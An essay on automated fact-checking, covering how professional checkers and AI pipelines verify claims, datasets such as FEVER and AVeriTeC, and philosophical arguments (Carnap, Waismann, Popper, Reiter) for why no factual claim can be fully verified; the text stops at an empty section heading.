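# The Limits of Automated Fact-Checking: Why Most Factual Claims Cannot Be Fully Verified

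## How claims are checked, by people and by machines

Fact-checking means finding out whether claims are true. Publishers of newspapers, magazines and books do it in-house before they print. Organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain publish checks of claims that politicians, journalists and social media users have already made. In automated fact-checking, software does some or all of this work. It takes a claim, searches for evidence and returns a verdict with its sources.

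A claim is a statement that evidence could support or contradict. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives "cubist art is beautiful" as a sentence that nobody can check, because it expresses a taste. "I woke up at 7 am today" is factual, but no outsider could collect the evidence. Evidence is any information beyond the claim that bears on it, such as a document, a table of statistics, a photograph or a record of who said the thing and when. The verdict is the final label, which can be supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence.

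Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the first two are more modest. Most systems trust a source, such as Wikipedia or search engine results, and the verdict records only whether the claim agrees with that source. If the source is wrong, a false claim can be labelled "supported". In *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking*, a review of language-processing tools, Das, Liu and colleagues (2023) add that the evidence may itself need a fact-check before anyone can rely on it.

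In a fictional example, a mayor says, "The city spent more on flood defences last year than in any year before." The council dates from 1950, but its published accounts cover only 1990 to 2025, and the earlier ones are on paper. Spending in 2025, the year the mayor means, was 12.0 million. The highest earlier figure in the published accounts is 9.5 million, in 2008, or 14.8 million in 2025 prices.

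### How a professional checks a claim

Fact-checkers cannot check every claim, so they must first choose which ones to check. According to *How we fact check*, Full Fact prioritises claims that could do the most harm, which may be ones that many people have shared online or that a party's candidates keep repeating. Its staff then work out what the speaker meant and examine the assumption behind the claim as well as its figures, because a correct figure can support a misleading point.

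The checker then asks the claimant for evidence. *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) puts this first of seven items because people seldom make a claim up from nothing and their own source is a good place to start. The mayor's office might send a finance department spreadsheet or a press release with no figures in it, and the checker could learn something from either about which years the mayor meant. If the office does not answer, the checker can still proceed under IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the rules that members of the International Fact-Checking Network sign. The checker may also carry on with the original claim if the speaker replies by adding caveats.

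Holan searches earlier fact-checks, several search engines with many wordings of the query, and specialised databases and newspaper archives that a Google search misses, then turns to experts and finally books. PolitiFact's reporters ask an expert, "Is there anyone whose opinion you respect that might disagree with you?" The last item on the list is a question for the checkers, "What else?" IFCN signatories also commit to using primary sources where suitable ones exist, and to checking every key element of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. For the mayor's claim, the primary source is the council's accounts. Thirty-six years of them are public and forty are on paper, so a thorough checker would have to go and read the paper ones.

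At Full Fact, a second researcher reviews every article before it is published. The article presents the evidence with links. IFCN members must include evidence that appears to support the claim as well as evidence that undermines it, in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work. PolitiFact also grades claims on a scale that ends in "Pants on Fire", a rating reserved for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous.

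Guo and colleagues reproduce a PolitiFact check that shows how much the reasons behind a verdict can matter. In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump claimed that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact put the gain under Trump at about 450,000 before the pandemic. It put the gain under Obama at 916,000, counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession, and explained why it considered that the fairest starting point. It rated the claim False. Because PolitiFact explained its choice, a reader who prefers another starting point can see where they disagree.

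A check like this can take a professional several hours or days. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney et al., 2021) cites research in which more than half the spread of some viral claims happened within ten minutes of posting. Much of the case for automation is that claims can spread faster than people can check them.

### The same work as a pipeline

In 2014 two computer scientists, Vlachos and Riedel, proposed treating fact-checking as a sequence of separate language-processing tasks, and many later systems were built that way. The usual steps are detecting a claim, retrieving evidence, judging the claim, and justifying the judgement.

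Claim detection software scans transcripts, news or social media posts and picks out the sentences worth checking. ClaimBuster, which Nakov and colleagues describe as the first such system, was trained on hand-labelled sentences to separate check-worthy factual claims from unimportant ones and from sentences that make no factual claim. Many systems then search for an existing fact-check of the same claim, since false claims often recur in new wording.

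Retrieval means finding and ranking the documents that bear on the claim. A system can rank only what is in its evidence store, the documents it can search, which may be a small curated collection or the whole web. Early systems ranked documents by the words they shared with the claim and gave rare words more weight, so a page of council accounts that shared "flood" and "defences" would rank above a page that shared only "city" and "year". Newer systems convert each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so these systems can match "flood defences" to a budget line headed "river embankments".

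The judge is the model that reads the claim and the retrieved evidence and gives the verdict. The first judges were classifiers trained on pairs of texts to tell whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The retrieved evidence severely limits what a judge can check. For example, a judge that receives only the accounts for 2025 can confirm the 12.0 million figure but cannot determine whether it is a record.

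Justification can be as simple as a list of the evidence. Guo and colleagues consider this weak, because a reader also needs to know how the system used the evidence and what it assumed. The 2026 edition of CheckThat!, a long-running series of shared research tasks, added writing a full fact-checking article as the final step (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*).

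Professional fact-checkers contact the mayor's office and an expert, but the pipeline has no step for either. One of the 2026 CheckThat! tasks partly substitutes for contacting the office. The software is given a post such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work" and has to find the paper the post refers to. Struß and colleagues explain that human checkers use the source in this way when a claim is false but no direct counter-evidence exists.

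### Two collections of claims

Researchers need many claims with known verdicts to train and test automated fact-checking systems. Two collections that have shaped the field differ in where their claims come from.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia. Annotators read a sentence from the introduction to one of about 50,000 popular pages, wrote a claim containing a single fact, and then altered it, for instance by negating it, swapping one entity for another or making it more specific. In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it. About one in six claims required several sentences. For example, to confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous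 county in the USA, a system has to combine the page on the riots with the page on Los Angeles County.

In FEVER, the label NotEnoughInfo means that Wikipedia does not settle the claim, and annotators were told to choose it when the evidence for another label was not explicit. Given a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer, they were to label "Shakira is Canadian" NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships. Expert annotators with no suggested time limit also searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the claims. Judged against this search, the ordinary annotators, who had two or three minutes per claim, had found 72% of the relevant sentences. The shortfall matters less than it sounds because it came mostly from claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which one expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings.

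FEVER's claims were written for the dataset. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead uses 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Annotators rebuilt each check from the web as a series of questions and answers, with an average of 2.6 questions per claim. For the mayor's claim, the questions might be "How much did the city spend on flood defences in 2025?" and "What was the highest annual figure before that?" Another annotator, who saw the questions and answers but not the original article, then gave a verdict and wrote a justification. If the two annotators' verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if the verdicts still differed, the claim was dropped.

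AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. In the test set, 62.0% of claims are refuted, because journalists tend to pick claims they suspect are false. Another 25.5% are supported, 6.3% have the conflicting/cherry-picking label and 6.2% lack enough evidence. When a second team relabelled 100 claims, agreement was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

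The annotators could use only evidence from before the date of the claim, as someone checking a new claim would have to. Even so, about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. A system would not have this leaked evidence for a new claim.

### One model for every step

For years most people close to this work expected machines to remain assistants. In *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking* (2018), Graves reviewed the research, interviewed fact-checkers and computer scientists, and concluded that much of the job required judgement and a sensitivity to context that were far beyond full automation. Graves expected systems to need human supervision for the foreseeable future, and saw their promise in helping journalists find and investigate claims. In *How does Automated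 Fact Checking work?* (2021), Full Fact still considered fully automated verification "a (very!) long way from being useful", partly because ordinary speech is so ambiguous and partly because nobody can simply look up the answers to the most interesting questions.

Language models that can use a search engine have since turned the pipeline into a loop. In *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a single model receives the claim and its date. At each turn it writes out some reasoning, then either sends a search query, opens a page, or stops and gives one of the four verdicts with a short rationale. The results of each search or page visit are added to the record, and the next turn starts from there, up to a limit of 30 calls to the search engine and page reader. Given the mayor's claim, such a model might find the figure of 12.0 million in the 2025 accounts, search for earlier years, find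 the 2008 figure, and then look for a price index, but it could not reach the paper accounts however long it searched. Because the same model searches and judges, its decision to stop also determines what evidence the verdict rests on.

A model can also follow rules written for professional fact-checkers. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the published guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instruction files on tasks such as splitting a claim into parts and judging whether two sources are independent. The model loads the files it needs for each step. Most of the benefit came from guiding the search.

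People already use such systems heavily, often by tagging a chatbot under a post on X. *Fact-check?* (Renault et al., 2026) reports that users sent the chatbots Grok and Perplexity 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests between February and September 2025.

By late 2026, a model can check a claim unattended, from the first search to a reasoned verdict. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) apply one to claims less than a day old, when evidence is still scarce. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, describes in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) leaving an agent running overnight on 82 photographs from X, and judges the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

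## Why no check of a factual claim is complete

An automated agent can read far more than a person, but it cannot verify a claim completely, that is, establish it so firmly that no further evidence could overturn it. Philosophers worked out why in the 1930s and 1940s, while arguing about meaning. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists in interwar Vienna, held that a sentence has factual meaning only if somebody could verify it. The rule's defenders and critics had to spell out what verifying a sentence would take, and it turned out to take more than anyone could do. Margalit later remarked in *Open Texture* that no one defended the rule any longer. The objections that defeated it apply equally to fact-checking.

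Discussions of fact-checking often confuse two theses. The logical thesis is that nobody can completely verify any claim about the world, whether it is "there is a cup on this desk" or "this is the largest flood budget in the city's history". The practical thesis is that people cannot settle many claims well enough for uses such as printing a verdict or deciding how to vote. Which claims these are depends on what records exist and who can access them.

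### Carnap's sheet of paper

A sentence is conclusively verifiable if some set of observation statements entails it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a course handout. This standard is strict because a sentence that meets it cannot be false if those observation statements are true.

Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, concluded in *Testability and Meaning* (1936) that no sentence about the world can be completely verified. He began with scientific laws. A law applies at every point in space and time, so it has infinitely many instances, but people can make only a finite number of observations. They can test one instance after another, and if none fails, their confidence in the law grows. Carnap called this confirmation and proposed that philosophers talk about it instead of verification.

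That much was already familiar. Carnap then applied the same reasoning to a sentence about a single object, "There is a white sheet of paper on this table":

1. To find out whether the sentence is true, we derive predictions from it and see whether they come true. We might look at the thing from closer up, and if we still had doubts, we could run physical and chemical tests on it.
2. The number of predictions we could derive is infinite.
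3. At any time, we have tested only a finite number of them.
4. Another test is therefore always possible, and it could go against the sentence.

So a sentence about a sheet of paper differs from a law of physics only in degree. The same goes for "the city spent 12.0 million on flood defences in 2025". If that is true, the payments should appear in the council's bank statements, the contractors should have matching receipts, next year's auditors should not change the figure, and so on.

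The argument depends mostly on step 1, because having infinitely many consequences does not by itself make a sentence impossible to verify. "Seven is a prime number" has infinitely many consequences, and a short calculation establishes the sentence and all of them. Likewise, if someone could establish the sentence about the paper just by looking, that would establish the predictions too.

Karl Popper, a critic of the Circle, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934) that looking is not enough to verify a statement. His example is "Here is a glass of water". The words "glass" and "water" refer to things that behave in regular ways, and a glance at one moment cannot show how a thing would behave at others. The statement therefore goes beyond the experience that prompts it. Anyone who thinks that perception gives knowledge needing no further support,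 as the nineteenth-century German philosopher Jakob Fries did, can still reject step 1. But this would help fact-checkers very little, because they seldom look at the thing itself. Carnap pointed out that people can use someone else's observations only by hearing or reading that person's report.

Carnap did not think this should trouble people much in daily life. After a few successful tests we often reach "a practically sufficient certainty" and stop. Whether to accept a sentence, reject it, or do neither until more evidence arrives is then a practical decision. The observations constrain the decision, sometimes so heavily that nobody could seriously decide otherwise, but no general rule fixes how much confirmation is enough. These three options correspond closely to the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". So the boundaries an automated system draws between these verdicts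 were either chosen by someone or result from how someone trained it.

Carnap also doubted that anyone could measure confirmation with a number. Hans Reichenbach, another philosopher of science, held that degrees of confirmation were probabilities. Carnap thought it might be possible only to rank sentences as better or worse confirmed, and that most pairs would not be comparable. On that view, there may be no fact about whether the evidence for a budget figure is stronger than the evidence for a medical claim.

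### Waismann's cat

Friedrich Waismann, another member of the Circle, found a different obstacle in the words of a claim. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote the main passages from his 1945 paper. Suppose you want to verify that there is a cat next door, so you go and look, stroke the animal, and hear it purr. Waismann asked what you should say if it later grew to a gigantic size, or if it could come back to life after dying. You might call it a new species, or a cat with extraordinary properties. The way people have used the word "cat" so far doesn't determine which description is correct.

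Waismann called this open texture. No definition of an empirical word settles every possible case, not even the exact scientific definition of gold. A substance might turn up that looks like gold and passes all the chemical tests for it but emits a new sort of radiation. Waismann answered the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might, and that this possibility is enough to show that we may one day have to change the definition.

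In *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, Ogleznev (2022) explains that verification is incomplete because the definitions of words are incomplete, and the definitions are incomplete because our descriptions of things are. Someone can always add another detail to a description, and any added detail might matter.

This incompleteness is stranger than Carnap's, because the further discovery in Waismann's cases leaves people without a right answer, whereas one of Carnap's further tests could show that the claim was false. Ogleznev compares these cases to one from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in which a bird that has passed every check for being a goldfinch suddenly explodes or starts quoting Virginia Woolf. Austin wrote that we would not say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch, because "we don't know what to say".

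Open texture is also different from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but Shapiro and Roberts note that we can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. We can't fix open texture this way, because we don't know in advance where the doubt will come from. They borrow an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. "Mother" was a clear word until medical technology made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the pregnancy, which nobody defining the word in 1900 could have anticipated.

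The flood budget raises a more everyday version of the problem. A council that began with walls and embankments in 1950 might, in 2025, buy a wetland that holds back flood water and is also a nature reserve. Knowing how the term "flood defences" was used earlier is not enough to determine whether the purchase counts. To add up the total, a checker has to choose a rule, because the records do not contain one.

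Many philosophers think Waismann was wrong about gold in particular. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a word like "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples we apply it to, and that science discovers what that nature is. On this view, if gold is the element with atomic number 79, then Waismann's radiating metal is gold if its atoms have 79 protons and isn't otherwise, whether or not anyone knows how many they have.

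Shapiro and Roberts take no position on this view, but they point out how little it covers. It does not obviously apply to words for things people make, such as "car" and "house". How we sort things also depends on our purpose. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Most of the words in claims that fact-checkers handle, such as "job", "crime" or "flood defences", are more like "house" than "gold". Even for gold, Kripke and Putnam answer only Waismann's argument. Carnap's argument still applies to finding out whether a particular lump has atomic number 79.

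A more damaging objection, raised in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, is that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. In the cat example, he asks whether you can be certain there is a cat next door, which is about knowledge, and then what you should call a creature that grows enormous, which is about meaning. The second question does not obviously bear on the first. If the word "cat" clearly applies to the animal as it is today, the mere possibility that it could someday grow enormous seems a poor reason to doubt the claim that there is a cat next door.

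Open texture is therefore a weak reason to doubt ordinary verdicts, but it explains why some of them change without new evidence about the claim itself. For decades a careful checker would have marked "the solar system has nine planets" as supported. Then astronomers found more bodies like Pluto, and in 2006 they adopted a new definition of "planet" that left Pluto out.

### "Never", "some" and "most"

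Evidence can settle some claims in one direction only. Popper called a statement strictly universal if, like "all ravens are black", it covers an unlimited number of cases with no restriction of place or time. A strictly existential statement, such as "there are white ravens", says that at least one of something exists. A single white raven refutes the first statement and proves the second. No number of black ravens can prove the first or refute the second, because nobody can search every place at every time.

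Claims with "never", "always" or "no one" often have the universal form. "A study shows that the river wall will fail" has the existential form. Claims of this type are hard to refute partly because, however many studies a checker reads, the study in question may be one they haven't read. Popper's account of the element hafnium suggests a remedy. Chemists had reason to expect an element with atomic number 72, but all attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties and they knew what to look for. Similarly, a claimant who names the university, the journal and the year has made a claim that a search can refute.

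Evidence cannot conclusively prove or refute some other claims. The University of Notre Dame handout gives the example "For every question, there is an answer". "Every disease has a cure" has the same form. Nobody can check every disease there will ever be, and refuting the claim would require showing that nothing could ever cure some particular disease, which is another universal claim. Claims about "most" of a group have a related problem. A count of ravens can establish that "most ravens are black" only with the added claim "these are all the ravens". A good random sample can strongly support a "most" claim without a full count, but cannot prove one.

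The mayor's claim about record spending, unlike the claim about ravens, covers a finite number of cases. Popper treated such claims as a separate class, and his example is that no human being now alive is taller than eight feet. Given enough time, somebody could measure everyone. The mayor's claim could likewise be checked in full with 75 comparisons, one for each year from 1950 to 2024. Published accounts are enough for 35 of them, and the rest would require going through a room full of ledgers.

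Refutation is less final than it looks, as Popper admitted, because somebody who wants to save a claim can always add an assumption, change a definition or reject the observation. Also, a prediction usually follows from several statements together, so when it fails, we can deduce only that at least one of them is false.

If the mayor meant spending in 2025 prices, the 14.8 million spent in 2008 refutes the claim, but only with the help of a price index that puts the rise in prices since then at about 56%. The mayor would be right about 2008 only if prices had risen by less than about 26%. A price index is very unlikely to be that far out, so the refutation is good enough for any newspaper, though it depends on the index as well as the accounts.

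### When a list is enough

A checker who finds no higher figure in a list wants to conclude that there was none. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter worked out what this inference requires in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, anyone would conclude that the flight does not make that trip. This conclusion relies on what Reiter called the closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the record is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown.

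Reiter's small example has four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three students, *A*, *B* and *C*. The database lists four facts: *a* teaches *A*, *a* teaches *B*, *b* teaches *B*, and *c* teaches *C*. A query for the teachers who do not teach *B* returns *c* and *d* under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption it returns nobody, because the database contains no statement that any teacher does not teach *B*. To get answers like the first without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to enter all eight missing pairs as negative facts. In larger databases the negative facts usually far outnumber the positive ones, so people leave them out and rely on the assumption.

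The closed-world assumption, in Reiter's words, "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If *d* joined the school last week and the office has not yet entered any classes, the closed-world answer could be wrong, and nothing in the database would show the error. So a list settles a claim only if the list is complete, and its completeness needs separate evidence. Reiter thought the assumption was justified in most applications of databases. Imielinski (1999), reviewing the paper two decades later, called the two readings equally reasonable. Which one to use depends on how the record was made, and the entries alone don't show that.

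In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), Reiter separated out two more assumptions that people make when they read a list. One is that the things in the list are all the things there are. The other is that different names stand for different things. All three matter for the flood budget:

- The list of years has to be complete. If the council took over from an older body that also built flood walls, then "any year before" might reach back beyond 1950.
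- Every payment has to be in the accounts under a heading that the checker has included. Money for a pumping station might be under "roads".
- Two headings have to mean two sums of money. If "river embankments" is part of "flood defences", a checker who adds them together counts the same money twice.

The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction. Suppose a record states that either firm *A* or firm *B* built a wall. The record does not establish that *A* built it, so under the assumption *A* did not. The same reasoning rules out *B*, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen when every entry is a plain fact or a rule with a single conclusion, as in an airline timetable. News reports and witness statements contain many either–or statements. They also have many gaps, so the open-world reading is usually the right one for them. FEVER's annotators followed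 this reading when they chose the label NotEnoughInfo.

Some lists are complete, in certain cases because an entry in the list is what makes the fact true. A British limited company comes into existence when the registrar registers it, so if no company of a certain name is on the register, no such company exists. The checker could still search an outdated copy or misspell the name, but these are small, ordinary risks.

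Mathematics is closed even in its concepts. Ogleznev explains that Waismann exempted logical and mathematical concepts from open texture, since the rule that generates the natural numbers leaves no doubtful cases. Waismann's example of a claim that nobody can check case by case was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But a proof can cover infinitely many numbers in finitely many steps. Popper's method for checking a proof was to break it into steps so small that anyone with the training can check each one. Computers now routinely check proofs this way.

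Fact-checkers use a little mathematics, which can be proved. They can prove that 12.0 is more than 9.5, but no proof can establish that the city spent 12.0 million in 2025 and 9.5 million in 2008.

### Evidence for the evidence

Those two figures are also claims. The 12.0 million in the published accounts is a finance officer's statement, based on ledgers. The ledgers are based on invoices, and the invoices rely on somebody's word that the contractors did the work. Checking a claim against evidence seems to produce more claims to check.

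Popper discussed this problem in the form that Fries had given it. If every statement needs another statement to support it, the chain of support never ends. We can avoid this by refusing to question some statements, which is dogmatism, or by holding that perception supports the last statement in the chain. Fries chose perception. Popper thought that an experience could cause somebody to accept a statement but could not justify it any more than "thumping the table" could.

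Popper's own solution was to stop at a statement that is easy to test and that the people involved agree on. They accept it provisionally, without proof, and anyone who doubts it can test it further. Popper compared science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders drive the piles only until they are firm enough to carry the building, without reaching solid ground.

Popper also drew a comparison with juries that fits fact-checking rather well. A jury follows a procedure to answer a sharply worded question of fact. The law can then act on the verdict, but a verdict isn't true just because a jury reached it, which is why a court can quash it. Similarly, people can act on a "supported" label from a careful procedure, but the label can still be corrected.

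This is a good answer as long as somebody could check further if needed. They could with audited accounts, because the ledgers and the auditors exist. With an anonymous source, a deleted post or a burned ledger, the checker stops because there is nothing further to test. The chain of sources may also be shorter than it looks. If three newspapers took the 12.0 million from the same press release, a checker who consults all three has only traced the figure back to that press release.

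### Knowing without ruling everything out

Someone could accept that no check is complete and still maintain that we know many things, including many that fact-checkers report. The main defence of this position is the theory of relevant alternatives. In 1970 the philosopher Fred Dretske described a man who takes his son to the zoo, sees some striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras", and tells his son that they are zebras. He has done nothing to rule out that they are mules the zoo has painted to look like zebras. Dretske thought that the man still knows they are zebras, because painted mules are not a relevant alternative. On this theory, to know something you need to rule out only the relevant ways it could be false.

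David Lewis gave a more detailed version in 1996. On his account, you know something if your evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Much of the theory consists of rules about what we may properly ignore. We may normally assume that perception, memory and other people's testimony are working as they should. We may not ignore a possibility we ought to consider likely, and we may ignore less when a mistake would be disastrous.

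Both versions have a drawback. If the man knows the animals are zebras, it seems he could deduce that they are not painted mules, and so know that too, without examining them. Dretske accepted that knowledge does not always carry over in this way, which many philosophers find hard to believe. Lewis avoided that conclusion by making knowledge depend on the conversation. Once somebody mentions painted mules, we are no longer ignoring them, so it is no longer correct to say that the man knows they are zebras. This seems to make knowledge too easy to destroy, since a reader could do so by replying "but what if the accounts are fake?" under any fact-check.

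Still, something like the theory must be right as a description of how good checkers behave, and it helps distinguish between the ways the mayor's claim could be false. The possibility that the finance department forged the 2025 accounts is like the painted mules. A checker may ignore it unless there is some reason to take it seriously, such as an auditor who resigned in protest.

A higher figure somewhere in the 40 years of paper accounts, such as in 1974, is not far-fetched, because the claim covers those years. A checker who skips them has not ruled out a relevant alternative. The checker might be able to rule out all 40 years without opening a ledger. If a published history of the council gave its total budget for every year, and the total stayed below 12.0 million until 1990, then no earlier year could have had a larger flood budget in cash terms.

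### How much is beyond practical reach

The replies do not refute the logical thesis. Carnap appeals to practical certainty and Lewis to properly ignored possibilities, but both concede that the evidence leaves some way for the claim to be false. They deny that this matters much, and they seem to be right. The thesis applies to every claim about the world, so it gives no reason to trust a verdict on the mayor less than a verdict on whether there is a cup on the desk. A system that answered "not enough evidence" on these grounds would have to give that answer to every claim about the world.

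The practical thesis must be supported separately by facts about records and people. Carnap distinguished between confirming a sentence and testing it. We can confirm a sentence if we know what observations would count for it, but we can test it only if we also know how to produce those observations. Many claims are confirmable but not testable. For example, we know what would confirm that a minister made a promise in a private meeting, but if there is no recording and the participants disagree, we don't know how to get that evidence.

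These practical limits can change over time, unlike the logical ones. In the 1930s the British philosopher A. J. Ayer used the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon as an example of one people could verify in principle but not in practice, because no rocket could take them there to look. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. Similarly, if the council scans its paper accounts, the mayor's claim will quickly become easy to check instead of very difficult.

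The evidence suggests that many claims cannot be checked in practice, but the exact share is hard to say and depends heavily on whose claims are counted. In AVeriTeC, 6.2% of the test claims had too little evidence. The share among all the claims that people make is probably much higher, because fact-checking organisations choose claims they expect to be able to check and have little reason to publish inconclusive investigations.

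Claims about causes and the future are the hardest to check. Popper analysed a causal explanation as a combination of particular facts and general laws. If a thread that can hold one pound broke because somebody hung two pounds on it, the particular facts are the weight and the thread's strength, and the law is that a thread breaks whenever its load exceeds its strength. A checker can look up the particular facts, but the law covers unlimited cases, so nobody can check them all. To check the claim "The new wall prevented a flood in 2025", a checker needs the river level, the wall's height, and a general account of where the water would have gone without the wall, because there can be no record of a flood that did not happen. For a prediction, some of the particular facts are also missing because they lie in the future.

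The table below sorts claims by what a checker would need to examine every case. It assumes each record is accurate, because the endless further tests that the logical thesis describes would add the same entry to every row.

| Type of claim | Flood example | What an exhaustive check would need | What the checker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single record | "The city spent 12.0 million on flood defences in 2025." | The 2025 entry | The entry, in the published accounts |
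| Count | "Spending passed 10 million in exactly one year from 1990 to 2025." | All 36 entries, and the further claim that none is missing | All 36, in the published accounts |
| "First" or "most" | "The city spent more in 2025 than in any year before." | The figures for 2025 and all 75 earlier years, and the further claim that there were no others | 2025 and 35 earlier years in the published accounts; the other 40 on paper |
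| "Never" | "Water has never come over the river wall." | A watch on the whole wall at every moment since its construction | Reports from times when somebody was looking; one reliable photograph of an overflow would refute the claim |
| Cause | "The new wall prevented a flood in 2025." | The river levels, and what the water would have done without the wall, which nobody can observe | River levels, and an engineer's model of the missing flood |
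| Prediction | "The wall will hold for the next fifty years." | Fifty years of waiting, with the same watch as for "never" | The design, the record of similar walls, and forecasts of river levels |

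## Choosing a claim and fixing what it says

Before anyone searches for evidence, someone has to decide whether a statement is checkable, whether it is worth checking, and what exactly it says. Those decisions alone can determine whether the same set of accounts supports or refutes the mayor's claim about record flood spending.

### Checkable and uncheckable claims

In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) list 15 kinds of sentence that they think nobody can usefully rate as true or false. Questions, commands and tautologies are easy to recognise, but opinions, predictions, vague claims and reports of personal experience are harder because they often look like statements of fact. The list is mostly based on the idea that a statement is true when it matches how things are. A prediction can't yet be rated this way because what it describes hasn't happened.

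The two researchers applied the list to a random sample of 858 checks that PolitiFact published between 2007 and 2019. They judged that in 92 of them (11%), PolitiFact rated an uncheckable claim. In 2012, for example, Mitt Romney said that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain. PolitiFact asked experts, who thought this could happen, and rated the claim "Mostly True". Nieminen and Sankari object that a plausible forecast is not the same as a mostly true one. PolitiFact also rated Donald Trump's claim to have been tougher on Russia than Barack Obama, although there is no agreed measure of toughness.

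The 11% figure is approximate. Where both researchers coded the same checks, their agreement on whether a claim was checkable was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and they sometimes gave different reasons for the same answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had similar trouble with a simpler question. Their three annotators marked which sentences in a chatbot's answers contained a factual claim. Agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, so practice helped a lot but did not eliminate disagreement.

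A checker can often check part of a claim that can't be checked in full. When Trump said that crime in Germany was "way up", PolitiFact checked whether it had risen at all. It hadn't, so PolitiFact didn't have to decide how large a rise counts as "way up". If somebody predicts that a river wall will hold for fifty years, a checker can at least find out whether the engineers' report gives it a design life that long.

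### The dispute over fact-checkers' methods

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, criticised fact-checkers for rating predictions and causal claims, for treating a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and for choosing claims in ways that could make a politician look more or less honest than they are. They traced these habits to the assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political disagreement. Anyone who assumes this will tend to see a politician's conflicting claim as a lie.

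The charge about bundling fits PolitiFact, but the charge about lying does not fit it well. Nieminen and Sankari found no check in their sample that accused a speaker of lying, but in 279 of the 858 checks (33%), PolitiFact had put several claims under one rating in a way that could mislead. For instance, Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans need mental healthcare, that Iowa has only 64 public beds for it, and that the numbers are similar across the country. PolitiFact rated all this "Mostly True". Its own evidence included an estimate of 11.2 million adults with serious mental illness, which makes the first part true, and figures of 2 beds per 100,000 people in Iowa and 11.7 nationally, which make the last part look false. Somebody who sees only the rating cannot tell which parts are true, though Nieminen and Sankari knew of no experiment on how readers interpret such ratings.

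Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from anecdotes, some of them from outlets that did not check facts regularly. She also offered a study of television advertisements from presidential campaigns, in which different fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that the study counted all grades of inaccuracy as the same, so two organisations agreed if one called an advertisement slightly misleading and the other called it false. Amazeen's reason was that the organisations' scales do not match, which is true, but combining the grades also makes agreement easier.

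In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that political bias could explain the agreement as easily as access to the truth. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about contested causes. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) repeated the point about bias in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*.

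Uscinski is right that agreement does not prove accuracy. Shared bias is a good explanation when checkers agree about what caused a recession, but a poor one when they agree about a figure in published accounts, which anyone can look up. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which four researchers rechecked ten statements that both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* had checked, without using any published fact-check. All four agreed on eight, three of the four agreed on the other two, and their results matched the published verdicts. Ten statements is very few, and the researchers may share the journalists' politics.

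The consistency studies do not help Amazeen on predictions and causes, because two checkers can agree about a forecast and both be wrong. But this is a reason to leave forecasts unrated, and checkers can also stop bundling claims. Neither complaint gives much reason to stop checking the claims that records can settle.

### Which claims get checked

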